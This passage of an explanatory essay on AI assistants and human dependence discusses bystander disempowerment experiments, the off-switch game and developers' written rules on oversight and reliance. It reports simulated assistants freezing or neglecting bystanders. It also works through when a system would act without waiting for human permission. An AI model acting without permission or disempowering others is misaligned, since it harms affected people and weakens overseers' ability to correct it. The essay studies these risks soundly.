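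Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by having the system assume that it might fail or turn against human power. As the lift example shows, the effect would depend on the probability the system assigned to this. Designers could set that probability much higher than the real one, as engineers design a bridge for more traffic than they expect. Nobody yet knows how well this works, because Heitzig and Potham analyze simplified situations and leave experiments to a companion paper.

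### Bystanders

An assistant can empower its user at someone else's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each containing a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and boxes sometimes blocked their way. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence over the surroundings than an assistant acting at random did.

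| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the grids, depending on the assistant. The assistants differed most when they could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for those movements.

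In some grids the assistant did harm by doing nothing, which is neglect by the distinctions used earlier. One bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached fewer of their goals, so a company selling personal assistants would be asking its customers to accept worse service for the benefit of people who aren't customers.

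The percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, but not how much they lost. The simulated people also never learned to work around the assistant, as real colleagues would. So the experiment doesn't measure how often real assistants disempower others. It does show that the choice of objective can make a big difference even when the grids and the assistant's abilities stay the same.

### Letting people correct the system

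Another approach is to make the system unsure what people want. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine can do better by learning from the person, including letting the person correct it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models shutdown as a game between a person and a machine. The machine moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

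Suppose the port's routing system is considering a new timetable. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the timetable would benefit the managers by 10 and a 40 percent chance that it would harm them by 10. The managers know which is true. The system's choices are worth:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4, because the managers will stop the timetable if it is harmful. The system only needs to share the managers' goals to reach this conclusion, even if it places no value on obedience.

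The incentive to wait shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the timetable is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. Waiting therefore gains only 0.1, which even a short delay might outweigh. If the system is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even though it might be wrong.

The incentive to wait also shrinks when people make mistakes. If the managers make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in the first example is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting only when e is below 0.4. Whenever the possible benefit and harm are equal, waiting is better only if the managers are wrong less often than the system would be. A system that is 99 percent sure would gain from waiting only if the managers were wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

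When the possible harm is greater, the system should wait for people even if they make more mistakes. If the timetable could do 100 of harm instead of 10, the system that is 99 percent sure should wait if the managers are wrong less than about 9 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and proves that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

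Managers' reliance on the system can therefore weaken its incentive to wait for their permission. Suppose the managers are wrong 5 percent of the time while the old dispatchers are there to advise them, and 30 percent of the time after the dispatchers retire. A system that is 80 percent sure of its timetables would wait in the first case and act without permission in the second, though its confidence has not changed.

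The same calculation can give the system a reason to keep people's judgment sharp. Suppose it expects ten decisions a year like the one it was 60 percent sure about. Training that cut the managers' errors from 30 to 10 percent would make waiting worth 2 more each time, or 20 a year. But this gives the system a reason only to teach managers to judge timetables, not to run the port alone. They could become very good at knowing when to switch the system off and still be unable to manage without it.

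### What developers' written rules allow

Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave and train it accordingly. They can ask it to accept correction even in cases where a system in the off-switch game would gain nothing by doing so. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even if it is confident in its reasoning. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put this above its other ethical principles, because training might have given the model bad values without anyone noticing.

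Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage people to depend on Claude when this isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if they have said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

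OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 and reorganised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Taken literally, this demands more than Anthropic's rule, because a finished answer often does little for someone's ability to act alone. But Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a set of defaults. Users and developers can override defaults (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), so a person who only wants answers can ask for them.

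The revised Spec also covers reflection, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Its example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the person think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism.

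If someone asks for the same spreadsheet formula for the tenth time, Anthropic's rule requires Claude to judge whether they would endorse continuing to rely on it this way, while OpenAI's lets the model offer to teach them the formula and then do whatever they choose. In practice, both models would probably give the formula and briefly offer to explain it, since Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives.

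Neither approach makes clear what to do when a person always declines the lesson and is steadily getting worse at their job. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model to handle difficult cases. Training can also work against written rules, since rewards for approval or return visits can favour reliance.

### Whose reflection counts, and who checks

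Relying on an assistant can change what people endorse. After three years of it, a bookkeeper might sincerely endorse an arrangement they would have refused at the start. A rule based only on their present opinion would therefore permit almost any dependence that had lasted long enough.

It would be better to ask users early whether they accept relying on the system, and to tell them what they stand to lose. Suppose the assistant warns a new bookkeeper that after a year of using it, most users can't prepare a tax return alone, and that relearning how takes about three weeks. A bookkeeper who accepts this has agreed to a specific loss and can still change their mind. If relearning took three years, their agreement should count for less, because they would have little chance of acting on a change of mind.

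One person's endorsement also leaves out everyone else affected. A radiologist might happily leave routine scans to an AI system, but patients would suffer if the radiologist could no longer spot its mistakes. In work like this, the people who bear the risk should have some say in which skills professionals have to keep.

In an ordinary conversation, the model has to judge whether the user would approve of relying on it, and the company then checks the model. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec and a broad group of its staff approves them. It has published a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it. It has also committed to optimising answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or time on the site that doesn't help them. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world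 AI usage* (2026) summarises one of that company's checks, the study of Claude conversations described earlier.

These checks are useful, but both companies have a financial interest in the result. Anthropic calls Claude central to its commercial success. Outside researchers can use tests such as HumanAgencyBench to see whether a model offers a lesson, but its replies don't show whether the user would have wanted one after thinking about it.

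To find that out, someone has to ask the users. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude, which could provide some evidence if independent researchers were able to study what people conclude. Researchers could also run a test without the company's help. They could ask 800 regular users whether they endorse their reliance on an assistant, block it for two weeks for a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone again. If approval fell from 80 to 60 percent among those who had gone without the assistant and stayed at 80 percent among the rest, about a quarter of the original approval would have depended on not having tried going without it.
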